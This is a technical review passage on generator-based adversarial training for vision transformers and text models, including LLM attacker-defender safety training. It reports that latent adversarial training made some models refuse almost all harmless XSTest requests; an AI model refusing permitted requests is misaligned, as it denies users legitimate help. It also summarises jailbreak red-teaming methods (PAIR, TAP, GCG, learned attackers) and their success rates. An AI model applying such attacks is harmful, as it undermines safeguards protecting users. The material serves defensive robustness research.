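Whether it can do this depends on the classifier and the size of the images. Jiang and colleagues' main generator has about 1.6 million weights, again assuming two convolutions per block, and it applies nearly all of them at every pixel. A ViT applies most of its weights once per token. Multiplying weights by pixels or tokens gives a rough count of the multiplications in one forward pass:

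| Classifier | Image width | Classifier | Generator | PGD steps at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 32 pixels | 22 billion | 1.6 billion | 1.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 224 pixels | 17 billion | 80 billion | 5.7 |
| ViT-g/14 | 224 pixels | 260 billion | 80 billion | 1.3 |

For an ImageNet ViT-B/16, the generator would need almost five times as many multiplications as the classifier. It would use more compute than five-step PGD and far more than the two-step recipe. A generator that shrinks the image in its middle layers would need much less compute, but Jiang and colleagues found training less stable with that design.

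The generator would add much less relative overhead for a ViT-B/2 on CIFAR-10, because the model processes 256 patches per image and so needs a lot of computation for such a small image. CIFAR-10 recipes also still use more attack steps than ImageNet recipes. Wu, Song and colleagues used ten, so a generator could save much more time there than on ImageNet.

These counts understate how long the generator takes to run. Jiang and colleagues' classifier, a wide ResNet, needs about 6.6 billion multiplications, so the generator should take about a quarter as long. Their measured times imply that it takes at least 1.7 times as long, about seven times the predicted figure. With the same correction, the generator-based method would take about 2.5 rounds for the ViT-B/2, still far fewer than the 11 rounds of ten-step PGD. For the ViT-g/14, it would take about as long as three-step PGD, so any saving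 would disappear.

The comparison also holds only if both methods need the same number of epochs and reach the same robustness. If the generator needs more epochs to produce useful perturbations, the extra epochs can cancel the compute saved in each one.

### Purifiers in front of a ViT

A purifier avoids the problems of joint training because it can clean the image for any classifier, including a ViT. *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a GAN-based purifier that adds random noise to an image, hides a quarter of it and fills in the hidden part. It does this four times, hiding a different quarter each time, so it regenerates every pixel.

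They then fine-tuned the purifier on FGSM examples, keeping the classifier frozen and adding its loss to the purifier's original loss. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning increased robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 59.57% to 72.85%, with 90.62% clean accuracy. The attack averaged over the purifier's random choices so that the randomness wouldn't hide the gradient.

Lin and colleagues evaluated robustness on only 512 images, so the 72.85% has a margin of error of about 4 points. Their classifiers were ResNets and wide ResNets. To use the method with a ViT, a developer would have to fine-tune the purifier again with the ViT's loss, because a purifier trained with a ResNet's loss may not remove the perturbations that fool a ViT.

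Imam, Huzaifa and Azz (2023), in *On enhancing the robustness of Vision Transformers*, placed a purifier in front of a ViT-B/16 that detected tuberculosis in chest X-rays with 96.3% accuracy on clean images. The purifier blurs an attacked image to mix the perturbation with the blur, then uses a diffusion model to reconstruct a sharp image. Imam and colleagues report that this removes adversarial noise effectively. But they computed the FGSM and PGD attacks on the ViT alone, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who also targets the purifier.

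Purifiers vary widely in effectiveness, even against attackers who don't account for them. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, four attacks succeeded 60% to 83% of the time against a purifier called NRP and 15% to 28% against DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model. These figures also depend on the classifier behind the purifier, so we can't use them to predict how well either purifier would protect a ViT.

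### Synthetic images help ViTs a great deal

The best evidence for any use of a generator with ViTs comes from extra training images. Wu, Song and colleagues took 50 million images from a diffusion model, a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. They trained ViTs on these and the real images using TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on clean and perturbed images. The table shows how a ViT-B/2 performed after 1,000 epochs with different mixtures, at a budget of 8/255:

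| Synthetic share of training images | Clean | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Synthetic images raised robust accuracy by almost 17 points and clean accuracy by slightly more. Even a 10% share of synthetic images helped substantially. Training on synthetic images alone was almost as good as the best mixture, so variety seems to have mattered more for the ViT than real photographs. In earlier work, the best share of synthetic images for wide ResNets was 80%, which fits the view that ViTs need more data.

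With longer training, the same ViT reached 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 71.07% for the best earlier wide ResNet. This small lead means little, particularly because Wu, Song and colleagues compared some of their settings on the test images. A larger ViT reached 74.97%, but it trained for 10,000 epochs, five times as many, so the gain doesn't show that attention is better than convolution.

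The diffusion model only supplied images, and a conventional ten-step attack perturbed them. Researchers could train a perturbation generator on the same images, which would give it a thousand times more than CIFAR-10 provides. The extra images might help the generator learn perturbations that work on new images, but they would also make it harder for one set of weights to store a good perturbation for each image.

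## Does the scheme work on text and language models?

Researchers have used a generator to make a text classifier more robust, and have trained chatbots to resist a second language model that learns to attack them. Both methods differ from the image scheme, because a generator can add 8/255 to a colour value but not to a word.

### Why text is harder

An image generator learns from the gradient of the classifier's loss, passed back through the perturbation. A text generator gives each word in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. Suppose it gives "film" 0.6 and "movie" 0.4 and picks the more likely word. Raising 0.6 to 0.61 doesn't change the classifier's input, so the generator's gradient is zero. When "movie" overtakes "film", the input jumps from one word to the other, and the gradient is undefined at that point.

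The perturbation budget is the other obstacle. A ship in a photograph still looks like a ship when every colour value moves by up to 8 levels, but no such limit works for sentences. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes one word and reverses the correct label, while rewording the whole review may leave it unchanged. Measuring the distance between embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, doesn't solve this, because words with opposite meanings appear in similar contexts and often have similar vectors. If a perturbation changes the correct label but the example keeps its old one, the classifier learns a wrong answer.

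### Ways round the discrete choice

A trainer can perturb the embeddings instead of replacing words. Embeddings are continuous, so the attack can take gradient steps on each token's vector, as FGSM and PGD do on pixels, without a generator. But the perturbed vector usually doesn't match any word, so the classifier trains on inputs that no attacker could type.

The gains on real text have been small. *Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness* (Zhao and Mao, 2023) collects earlier results on AdvGLUE, a set of adversarial examples for five language tasks. BERT-base, an early pre-trained transformer, averaged 38.6% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. FreeLB, which perturbs the embeddings, raised this to 40.7%. CreAT, which looks for perturbations that affect the network's contextual representations, reached 42.6%.

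Soft tokens keep the generator but delay its choice of a word. The classifier receives the average of all the word vectors, weighted by the generator's probabilities, instead of the vector for one word. In the example above, that is 0.6 times the vector for "film" plus 0.4 times the vector for "movie". The gradient can now reach the generator, but the mixture isn't a word either, and its effect may disappear once the generator picks one.

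With reinforcement learning, the generator produces real words and receives a reward when the classifier makes a mistake on them. Training then makes rewarded texts more likely. This requires no gradient from the classifier, but the generator learns only from the texts it tries, so it usually needs many attempts.

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) trains detectors of machine-written text against adversarial examples. A small trained network scores each token's importance, and the attack perturbs the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens.

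A trainer can also search for harmful word substitutions separately for each example. Zhao and Mao point out that this typically takes hundreds to thousands of queries per example. Text researchers therefore have the same reason to want a generator as image researchers, who want to avoid the computation PGD requires.

### A generator for a text classifier

Zhao and Mao's framework, GenerAT, is the closest published test of the scheme on an attention model that turned up in the search for this topic. Both networks are transformers, and they share one embedding layer. An attack has four steps:

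1. The classifier reads a sentence, and the attack computes the sign of the loss gradient with respect to the embeddings, multiplied by ε.
2. The attack masks some of the tokens at random and adds the perturbation to the embeddings of the masked sentence.
3. The generator, which learned during pre-training to fill in masked words, proposes a word for each gap.
4. These words replace the originals, and the rest of the sentence stays the same.

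In Zhao and Mao's illustration, "I like this funny movie" becomes "I enjoy this funny film". The two networks share their embeddings, so a step computed on the classifier is also a step in the generator's input space, and the gradient doesn't have to pass back through the choice of words.

The classifier then minimizes

L = L_task + 1.5 · L_PTD + 4 · L_SKL

L_task is the ordinary loss on the original sentence. L_PTD is the loss for perturbed-token detection, in which a second output marks each token of the changed sentence as original or replaced. L_SKL measures how far the classifier's predictions for the two sentences differ. No term compares the prediction for the changed sentence with the label, so the classifier is trained only to make that prediction match the one for the original sentence.

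GenerAT lacks a central part of the image scheme, because its generator is never trained to raise the classifier's loss. Zhao and Mao don't update any weights during the attack, and they give the generator no training objective of its own. It changes only through the embedding layer, which is trained with the classifier. The generator learned to choose plausible words in pre-training, and Zhao and Mao relied on the perturbed embeddings to push it towards harmful ones. They didn't report whether its words raised the loss more than ordinary fill-ins would.

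#### What the training achieved

The classifier was DeBERTa-v3-large, which has 436 million weights. AdvGLUE tests it on sentiment (SST-2), duplicate questions (QQP) and three tasks about the relation between two texts (MNLI, QNLI and RTE). Its examples come from 14 kinds of attack, and human annotators checked them. These are the accuracies on the adversarial examples:

| Training | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
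|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.2% | 69.3% | 64.2% | 63.2% | 79.0% | 66.9% |
| Attack and L_SKL, no detection | 62.1% | 75.6% | 68.5% | 65.5% | 83.9% | 71.1% |
| Detection, no attack or L_SKL | 65.4% | 78.2% | 71.9% | 67.8% | 85.2% | 73.7% |
| Full method | 69.6% | 89.7% | 78.5% | 73.6% | 88.9% | 80.1% |

The full method gained 13 points over ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. Detection alone accounts for almost 7 of those points, more than the attack and L_SKL together gained without it. Zhao and Mao don't explain which replaced words the detector trained on when they removed the attack. If the generator still supplied those words but without the gradient, much of the benefit comes from ordinary word replacement.

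The choice of classifier also helped, because DeBERTa-v3 had already learned to spot replaced tokens during pre-training. *RTD-Guard* (2026) argues that such pre-training alone enables a model to find adversarial substitutions. Earlier, *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (2019) used BERT to decide whether each token had been changed. Detection methods typically then restore the original words, whereas Zhao and Mao use detection only as an extra training signal.

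The paper's headline comparisons are less useful than the table. GenerAT beat Match-Tuning, the best earlier fine-tuning method listed, by 34 points. But Match-Tuning used BERT-large, and ordinary fine-tuning of DeBERTa already beat Match-Tuning by 21 points. The paper also reports a 10-point lead over ChatGPT's 70.1%, but ChatGPT was prompted, not fine-tuned on the tasks. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 scored 48.7%, or 51.6% with ten worked examples, so this baseline depends heavily on the version and the prompt.

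The evaluation was also not very demanding. AdvGLUE's examples were fixed before GenerAT existed, so they work like a transfer attack. Zhao and Mao chose the loss weights using adversarial examples from the benchmark itself, which may have raised the scores a little.

A further test used TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms. GenerAT kept 75.6% accuracy on IMDB film reviews and 44.0% on AG News, a set of news articles. The best earlier methods kept 54.3% and 42.4%, but again with different base models. The lead on AG News is too small to mean much.

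GenerAT's accuracy on clean text averaged 92.4%. Zhao and Mao concluded that the method doesn't reduce clean accuracy, but they didn't report clean accuracy for DeBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning, so a small loss remains possible.

GenerAT does not solve the budget problem either. Zhao and Mao left out any check on meaning because automatic checks needed different thresholds for different datasets. One of their examples contains two questions about an astronaut dying on the International Space Station. The adversarial version moves the death in the first question to Mars but leaves the second on a station, so the questions no longer mean the same thing. Training the classifier on such a pair with L_SKL would teach it to ignore a real change in meaning.

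### When language models attack and defend

In attacker-defender training, the attacker is a language model that rewrites a seed request, and the chatbot, called the defender, answers the rewritten request. A chatbot has no fixed list of labels to check its answer against, so a judge, usually another language model, scores the answer. The defender's reward is high for safe answers, and the attacker's is high for unsafe ones. Some of the seeds are harmless, and refusing those lowers the defender's reward, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

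Neither model needs the other's gradient. Several of these methods use GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that generates several outputs for the same input and makes the better ones more likely. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the first two answers count as +1 and the others as −1. If all four receive the same reward, they provide no training signal, so an attacker that never succeeds can't learn from its failures.

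#### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both roles, a method they call Self-RedTeam. They used WildGuard, a safety classifier with 7 billion weights, as the judge.

The most useful comparison is between self-play and training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. On adversarial requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, the original Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time. Training on fixed attacks lowered this to 50.5%, and self-play to 37.2%. On the DAN benchmark, the two methods were almost equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%.

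Both runs also included ordinary fine-tuning on conversations. Without this fine-tuning, self-play reduced the WildJailbreak figure further, to 27.2%, but the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. With the fine-tuning, the win rate was 38.1%.

The learning defender also kept the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. This supports the concern that a generator trained against a frozen image classifier will settle on a narrow pattern, though the tasks are very different.

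Liu and colleagues also proved that the defender would be safe against every prompt if training reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt gave the defender a negative expected reward, the attacker would switch to it, and the defender could then do better by refusing, which the proof assumes is worth zero. An image classifier cannot refuse, because it has to return a label. However, the guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy, and real training may never reach the equilibrium.

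*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the result by requiring the defender to respond optimally to every possible prompt, including ones the attacker never sends. Liu and colleagues' equilibrium only guarantees a non-negative reward on average over the defender's possible answers to a prompt, so an occasional answer could still be unsafe. Wen and colleagues' equilibrium rules this out, but they also can only approximate it in practice.

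#### Two separate models

Wen and colleagues alternate between training attackers and training separate defenders, arguing that opposite objectives pull shared weights in conflicting directions. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, also object to sharing weights, but because they consider a model that can write harmful attacks when asked to be already unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains two models at the same time.

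AdvGame also changes the attacker's goal, rewarding it when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. If the attacker's reward were just the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. The judge compares two answers and picks the better one, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than scoring each answer separately.

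They attacked three versions of Qwen2.5-7B with methods that adapt to the model under test. These are the shares of harmful requests from HarmBench for which the attacks succeeded:

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam against PAIR and TAP, which produce readable prompts, but slightly worse against GCG, which uses the defender's gradients and can produce unreadable text. Using separate weights for the attacker and defender probably doesn't explain most of the difference. In another test, Paulus and colleagues replaced the comparisons with scores and used GRPO. This made AdvGame much more like Self-RedTeam but kept the two models separate. Attacks from HarmBench's fixed set then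 succeeded 14.9% of the time, close to Self-RedTeam's 16.8% and far above the full method's 4.7%.

#### How much does a learning attacker add?

Paulus and colleagues also changed one part of AdvGame at a time. In the version with a fixed attacker, the attacker learned to produce output in the right format but not to get better at attacking. The table gives attack success rates on three fixed sets of prompts:

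| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training against a fixed attacker cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak by 53 percentage points, to 16.6%. Training against a learning attacker cut it further, to 8.5%, but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The last row concerns the models that generate the training text. AdvGame uses a moving average of recent weights for these models, which makes training steadier. This and the choice of judge mattered more than whether the attacker learned.

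The strength of the attacker may matter too. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares its set-up to a GAN and uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. On WildJailbreak, training against a 7-billion-parameter attacker reduced the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 85.9% to 31.7%, while training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker reduced it to 21.2%. This is only one comparison, but it fits the small gains that better attackers gave image classifiers.

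These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Paulus and colleagues, who used a different judge and measured 69.6% for the same untrained model. In an image test, both groups would at least agree on which answers were wrong.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that the defender dominated when both models started untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding new ones. Wang and Yu had the same problem with image classifiers and gave their generator extra steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the attacker against a fixed defender. Without this, the average success rate on WildJailbreak was 32.1% instead of 21.8%, but the standard deviation over three runs was 16.9 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

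#### Narrow attacks and forgotten defences

Co-training doesn't always keep attacks varied. The attacker trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues came to use only a narrow set of framings, and two methods for making its word choice less predictable didn't fix this. The researchers suspected that this lack of variety was why their defender remained weak on DAN.

In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) address both this problem and forgetting, where the defender loses its resistance to earlier attacks. They sort attacks into 120 types by subject and style, and measure variety as the entropy of the attacker's choices among these types divided by log 120. An attacker that uses all types equally scores 1, while one that uses only four equally scores about 0.29. To measure forgetting, they replay old successful attacks and check whether those attacks now succeed more often.

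The attacker earns extra reward for using neglected types, and the defender trains on a mixture of new and old attacks. For each stored attack, Yu and colleagues count successes s and failures f and estimate its chance of success as (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). An attack with one success and one failure and another with ten of each both get 0.5, but the first estimate is less certain. The method therefore ranks attacks by a random draw from each estimate's distribution, so an uncertain attack sometimes gets another trial. It also shrinks the counts every round, because old results become less informative as the defender changes.

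Yu and colleagues report better robustness to unfamiliar attacks with no loss of general ability. Zhao, Mahmoud and Alwidian suspected similar forgetting in their image classifier, where storing old perturbations would be much simpler.

### Perturbing vectors instead of prompts

Embedding-space training uses gradients to perturb the vectors that represent the prompt and trains the language model to answer safely anyway, so it needs no attacker model. Latent adversarial training does the same with the vectors in the model's hidden layers. Both can use gradient steps because the vectors are continuous, but they may also train the model against internal states that no prompt could produce.

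Liu and colleagues compared self-play with LLM-LAT, a latent method. LLM-LAT almost eliminated harmful answers, but the models also refused many harmless requests. On XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, the share of these requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%, and the share that Qwen2.5-7B answered fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. After self-play, Llama answered 94.8% and Qwen answered 96.4%.

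This is one comparison by researchers with a competing method, and it doesn't show that perturbing vectors always causes excessive refusals. Self-play trained the defender on disguised harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which may explain much of its advantage. A method that perturbs vectors could also train on more harmless requests.

### Which features of the image scheme survive?

The two approaches to text keep different parts of the original scheme:

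| Feature of the image scheme | GenerAT | Attacker-defender training |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker trains to cause mistakes | No | Yes |
| The classifier's gradient reaches the attacker | Yes, as an input | No, the attacker receives rewards |
| A norm limits the change to the input | No | No, a judge checks the meaning |
| The right answer is known in advance | Yes, assuming the meaning hasn't changed | No, a judge decides |

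Using a judge instead of a norm creates a weakness that the image scheme doesn't have. An image generator with a tanh output can't exceed its perturbation budget, but a language model can learn to change the request's meaning and still be rewarded. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, only about 60% of its rewritten requests stayed faithful to the original, even though the attacker was rewarded for faithfulness. Paulus and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which an unfaithful request can never win a comparison against a faithful one.

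Training one attacker for all inputs still saves time with language models. Liu and colleagues note that some earlier methods ran a separate search for each attack, which could take hours, whereas a trained attacker simply generates one. However, self-play took 44–48% longer than training the defender on fixed attacks.

The amortisation gap also remains. With ten attempts per request, AdvGame's own attacker succeeded against its defender on 11.3% of requests, about as often as PAIR and TAP, which search for readable prompts separately for each request. GCG, which doesn't keep its prompts readable, succeeded on 25.3%, so the defender remained more exposed to a kind of text that its training attacker did not learn to produce.

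## Which experiments would test whether it carries over?

The most direct test is to train a vision transformer and a similar convolutional network, using PGD in some runs and a generator in others. The scheme carries over if the generator compares as well with PGD on the transformer as it does on the convolutional network. About 50 training runs could reveal a difference of several percentage points. A smaller difference would take more runs to detect, because robust accuracy varies with the random seed and the test images.

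### What to measure

Let R be a classifier's robust accuracy under a fixed set of attacks. The carry-over difference is

C = (R of the ViT with generator training − R of the ViT with PGD training) − (the same difference for the convolutional network)

The following numbers are invented:

| Classifier | PGD training | Generator training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 50% | 48% | −2 |
| Convolutional network | 47% | 48% | +1 |

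Here, replacing PGD with the generator lowers the ViT's score by 2 points and raises the convolutional network's by 1, so C is −2 − 1 = −3 points. A researcher who compared only the two generator-trained classifiers might conclude that the method works equally well on both designs, because both reach 48%.

C can also mislead if reported alone. If the generator trailed PGD by 10 points on both classifiers, C would be zero, but there would be no reason to use the generator, so researchers should report both differences as well as C. The comparison is also easier to interpret if PGD training makes the two classifiers about equally robust, since a point of accuracy may be harder to gain at 70% than at 40%.

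### The core experiment

ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt from Singh and colleagues' ImageNet experiments would make a good pair to compare. They have the same layout and similar numbers of weights, but ViT-S mixes patches with attention and the ConvNeXt uses convolution. When neither had a convolutional stem, they were almost equally robust after the same PGD training.

On CIFAR-10, the patches should be 2 pixels wide. With 4-pixel patches, the image becomes a grid of only 8 × 8 positions. A ConvNeXt filter spans 7 × 7 positions, so it could cover most of the image at once, much as attention does. With 2-pixel patches, the grid has 16 × 16 positions and one filter covers about 19% of them.

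The training recipes must match too. *EasyRobust* trains its ViTs for 300 epochs with AdamW, label smoothing and an average of recent weights, but its convolutional networks for 90 epochs with SGD and no label smoothing. The 4-point lead of its ViT-S/16 over ResNet-50 could therefore come from the recipe. Tang and colleagues warn that slight differences in architecture or training may outweigh the gain from a defence.

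Both classifiers should start from the same kind of weights, for example from ordinary training on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, because CIFAR-10 has too few images to train a ViT well from random weights. Researchers would then train each one in five ways:

1. With no attack, to measure how vulnerable the classifier is without a defence.
2. With FGSM from a random starting point, to find out whether a cheap, fixed attack does as well as a learned one.
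3. With PGD, the baseline in C.
4. With an image-only generator that takes five steps per classifier update, as in Wang and Yu's method. The single-step version that Jiang and colleagues tried gave almost no robustness.
5. With a gradient-fed generator, which gave the best results on convolutional networks.

Testing five methods on two classifiers, with three seeds each, requires 30 runs. The convolutional runs also test the implementation. If the gradient-fed generator does badly there too, the researchers may have set it up wrongly, and a bad result on the ViT would be weak evidence that the method doesn't carry over.

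Every method should get the same number of trial runs for choosing learning rates and other settings. Generators have more settings than PGD, so unlimited tuning would favour them. Researchers could set aside 5,000 of the 50,000 training images to compare settings and use the test images only once, at the end.

#### Equal compute

The four methods that use an attack should each get the same number of hours on the same hardware. In Jiang and colleagues' timings, 100 epochs with the gradient-fed generator took about 17 hours. Based on those timings, four-step PGD could run for an estimated 105 epochs in that time, and one-step FGSM for an estimated 272. The numbers will differ for a ViT, so researchers would have to time each method on each classifier.

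When Zhao and colleagues trained for longer, accuracy under PGD fell slightly, so each run should save its weights at regular intervals and keep the version with the highest PGD accuracy on the 5,000 images set aside.

A ViT-S with 2-pixel patches needs roughly as many multiplications per image as Jiang and colleagues' wide ResNet, so we can roughly estimate the total time from their run times. At 17 hours for each of the 24 runs with an attack and 3 hours for each of the six without, the experiments would take about 430 hours, or 18 days, on one 2080 Ti, the graphics card they used. This excludes the trial runs and the final attacks.

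#### Moving to ImageNet

An experiment on ImageNet would test whether the result holds for larger images and for ViTs with ordinary 16-pixel patches. Both classifiers would start from weights pretrained on clean ImageNet images, and the perturbation budget would be 4/255. The pretrained models would also serve as the undefended classifiers, without further training.

To save computation, researchers could limit this stage to FGSM, PGD and whichever generator did better on CIFAR-10. That adds 18 runs and brings the total to 48. The generator would need a design that uses less computation, because one that works at full resolution can use more than the classifier.

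### How many seeds and test images?

If researchers test a classifier with true robust accuracy p on n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.5 points when p is near 50% and n is 10,000. C combines four accuracies. If their errors are independent, its standard error is √4 × 0.5 = 1 point, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 2 points either way.

In practice the errors are not independent, because all four classifiers are tested on the same images and some images are hard for all of them. Pairing uses this by comparing the classifiers image by image. Images that the PGD-trained and generator-trained ViTs both get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference between them, so the standard error of a small difference is about √(number of disagreements)/n, where n is the number of test images.

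Two classifiers with 50% accuracy and independent errors would disagree on about 5,000 of 10,000 images, so the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be 0.71 points. If they disagree on only 2,000, the standard error falls to 0.45 points. With 2,000 disagreements on each side, the standard error of C is about √4,000/10,000, or 0.63 points. Without pairing, researchers would need about 25,000 test images to get the same standard error, and CIFAR-10 has only 10,000.

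The choice of test set matters even more on ImageNet. *EasyRobust* runs AutoAttack on 5,000 images, which would give C a standard error of 0.9 points at the same rate of disagreement. The standard error would be 2 points with the 1,000 images that Croce and Hein used.

These figures cover only the choice of test images. Training the same classifier again with another seed also changes its accuracy, and Jiang and colleagues, Wang and Yu, and Zhao and colleagues all report robust accuracies without a measure of this spread. If s is the standard deviation between seeds and k is the number of seeds, seed variation adds 4s²/k to the squared standard error of C. The table shows the total standard error, with paired images, for two assumed values of s:

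| Seeds per method | s = 0.8 points | s = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

With three seeds and s = 0.8, the confidence interval extends slightly more than 2.2 points either way, because three seeds give only a rough estimate of s. An experiment of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. If s were 2, the true difference would have to be almost 7 points for the same chance of detection. Wang and Yu's results for the same generator design differed by 11 points between two experiments, so a large s is plausible. The first three seeds would show whether the experiment needs more seeds.

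Researchers can also pair the seeds by giving the PGD run and the generator run the same starting weights and the same order of training images. This lowers the standard error of C if the runs' random variation partly cancels, but the runs may soon diverge, so the benefit could be small.

The results should include every run. Jiang and colleagues report the worst of five runs, though it isn't clear whether the seeds changed the training or only the attack. The worst of five training runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. If the standard deviation is s = 0.8 points, comparing the worst run with a single run of another method would bias the result by almost a point.

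A wide confidence interval that includes zero doesn't show that the scheme carries over. Researchers should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, say 3 points, and claim success only if the whole interval for C lies above −3. A result of −1 ± 2.2 would just miss, because its interval extends down to −3.2. They should name one main comparison beforehand, such as the gradient-fed generator at 8/255, because with several generators, budgets and attacks, some comparison is likely to look good by chance.

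### Follow-up experiments

If C is negative, the generator may have produced weaker attacks against the ViT than against the convolutional network. Researchers can check this during training by computing each model's loss under PGD and under the generator on the same held-out images. The difference between the two losses estimates the amortisation gap. If the gap is much larger for the ViT, the generator is the likely problem.

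Zhao and colleagues used another measure that would be easy to apply here. They gradually scaled up a perturbation on one picture of a ship and noted the size at which a wrong class scored higher than "ship". PGD needed the smallest perturbation, their generator a larger one and FGSM the largest. One picture is weak evidence, but the same measurement on thousands of images would show how close each generator comes to PGD.

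One experiment would replace the convolutional generator with a transformer generator that uses the same amount of compute. If the convolutional generator's narrow view of the image weakens its attacks, this change should help the ViT more than the convolutional classifier, especially when the generator receives no gradient as input. Wang and Yu found that the generator's architecture had little effect, and suggested this was because their generators had such similar output layers. But Zhao and colleagues concluded that the generator's structure does matter, though they mainly varied its input. Testing both kinds of input on both classifiers would take 12 new runs.

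**Generator steps per update.** This experiment would test whether image-only generators fail when the classifier learns too quickly for them. Researchers could compare 1, 5 and 25 generator steps and leave everything else unchanged, including the number of epochs. The versions with more steps would take longer, but equal compute is less important when testing the cause of failure. The five-step runs already exist, so this also needs 12 new runs.

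One experiment would test whether the classifier benefits from a generator that adapts to it. Researchers would train a generator against an undefended classifier, freeze the generator, and train a new classifier on its perturbations. Wang and Yu ran a similar comparison with ensemble adversarial training, which adds fixed adversarial examples from an ordinary network to the training set. On CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier had 11.35% accuracy under white-box PGD, compared with 44.28% for one trained against a generator that kept learning.

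In one black-box test, ensemble training, which uses fixed examples, gave 85.19% accuracy and generator training gave 79.48%. The PGD perturbations in that test came from another ordinary network. When they came from a PGD-trained network, generator training did better, with 74.04% accuracy compared with 67.41% for ensemble training. A frozen generator might therefore be enough against some black-box attackers. Six runs would test this on both classifiers.

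Training a ViT against a generator that spreads faint noise over the whole image may leave it vulnerable to large changes in one patch. Researchers could train one version on patches alone and another on a mixture of patches and faint noise, then test both versions against each attack. A third version, trained with patches computed by PGD, would show whether the generator improves on ordinary patch training. The three versions need 18 runs. If the hypothesis is right, the mixture should improve patch robustness with little loss of accuracy under faint noise.

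**Stabilisers.** Researchers should also add L2 attention and spectral normalisation, each separately, to the PGD-trained ViT, because either might make any ViT more robust. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that L2 attention raises accuracy from 45% to 49% with the generator and from 48% to 50% with PGD. The gain is 4 points with the generator and 2 with PGD, and only the 2-point difference suggests that L2 attention helps the joint training in particular. Wang and Yu's gradient regulariser has no equivalent in PGD training, so researchers can only compare generator training with and without it.

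If the generator settles on a narrow pattern, more varied perturbations may also help. Baytaş and Deb describe an earlier recursive generator with a diversity loss, which rewards it for producing different attacks. Adding this loss without otherwise changing the generator would test whether the variety of attacks matters separately from their strength.

A text experiment could compare a transformer with a convolutional classifier of similar size, training each in four ways: with ordinary fine-tuning, with a fixed generator that fills in masked words, with the same generator trained to cause mistakes, and with a separate word search for each example. The fixed generator is important because GenerAT's generator was never trained to raise the classifier's loss. With three seeds, this takes 24 runs. Test attacks should target each finished classifier, and human readers should check a sample to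 confirm that the correct label hasn't changed.

### How to test the finished classifiers

AutoAttack at the training budget should be the minimum, with the result of each of its four attacks reported separately. A large gap between them is informative. One defence that Croce and Hein tested kept 89.48% accuracy under the version of PGD with cross-entropy loss and 0% under the version with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

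DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this loss at −0.4 but makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss almost vanish.

AutoAttack's gradient-free attack, Square Attack, matters too. On MNIST, the generator-trained classifier of Jang and colleagues kept 93.56% to 94.74% accuracy under AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks, but 88.00% under Square Attack. Square Attack was also the strongest of the four against the PGD-trained MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues, but it lowered that classifier's accuracy by only 2 points more than the best gradient-based attack.

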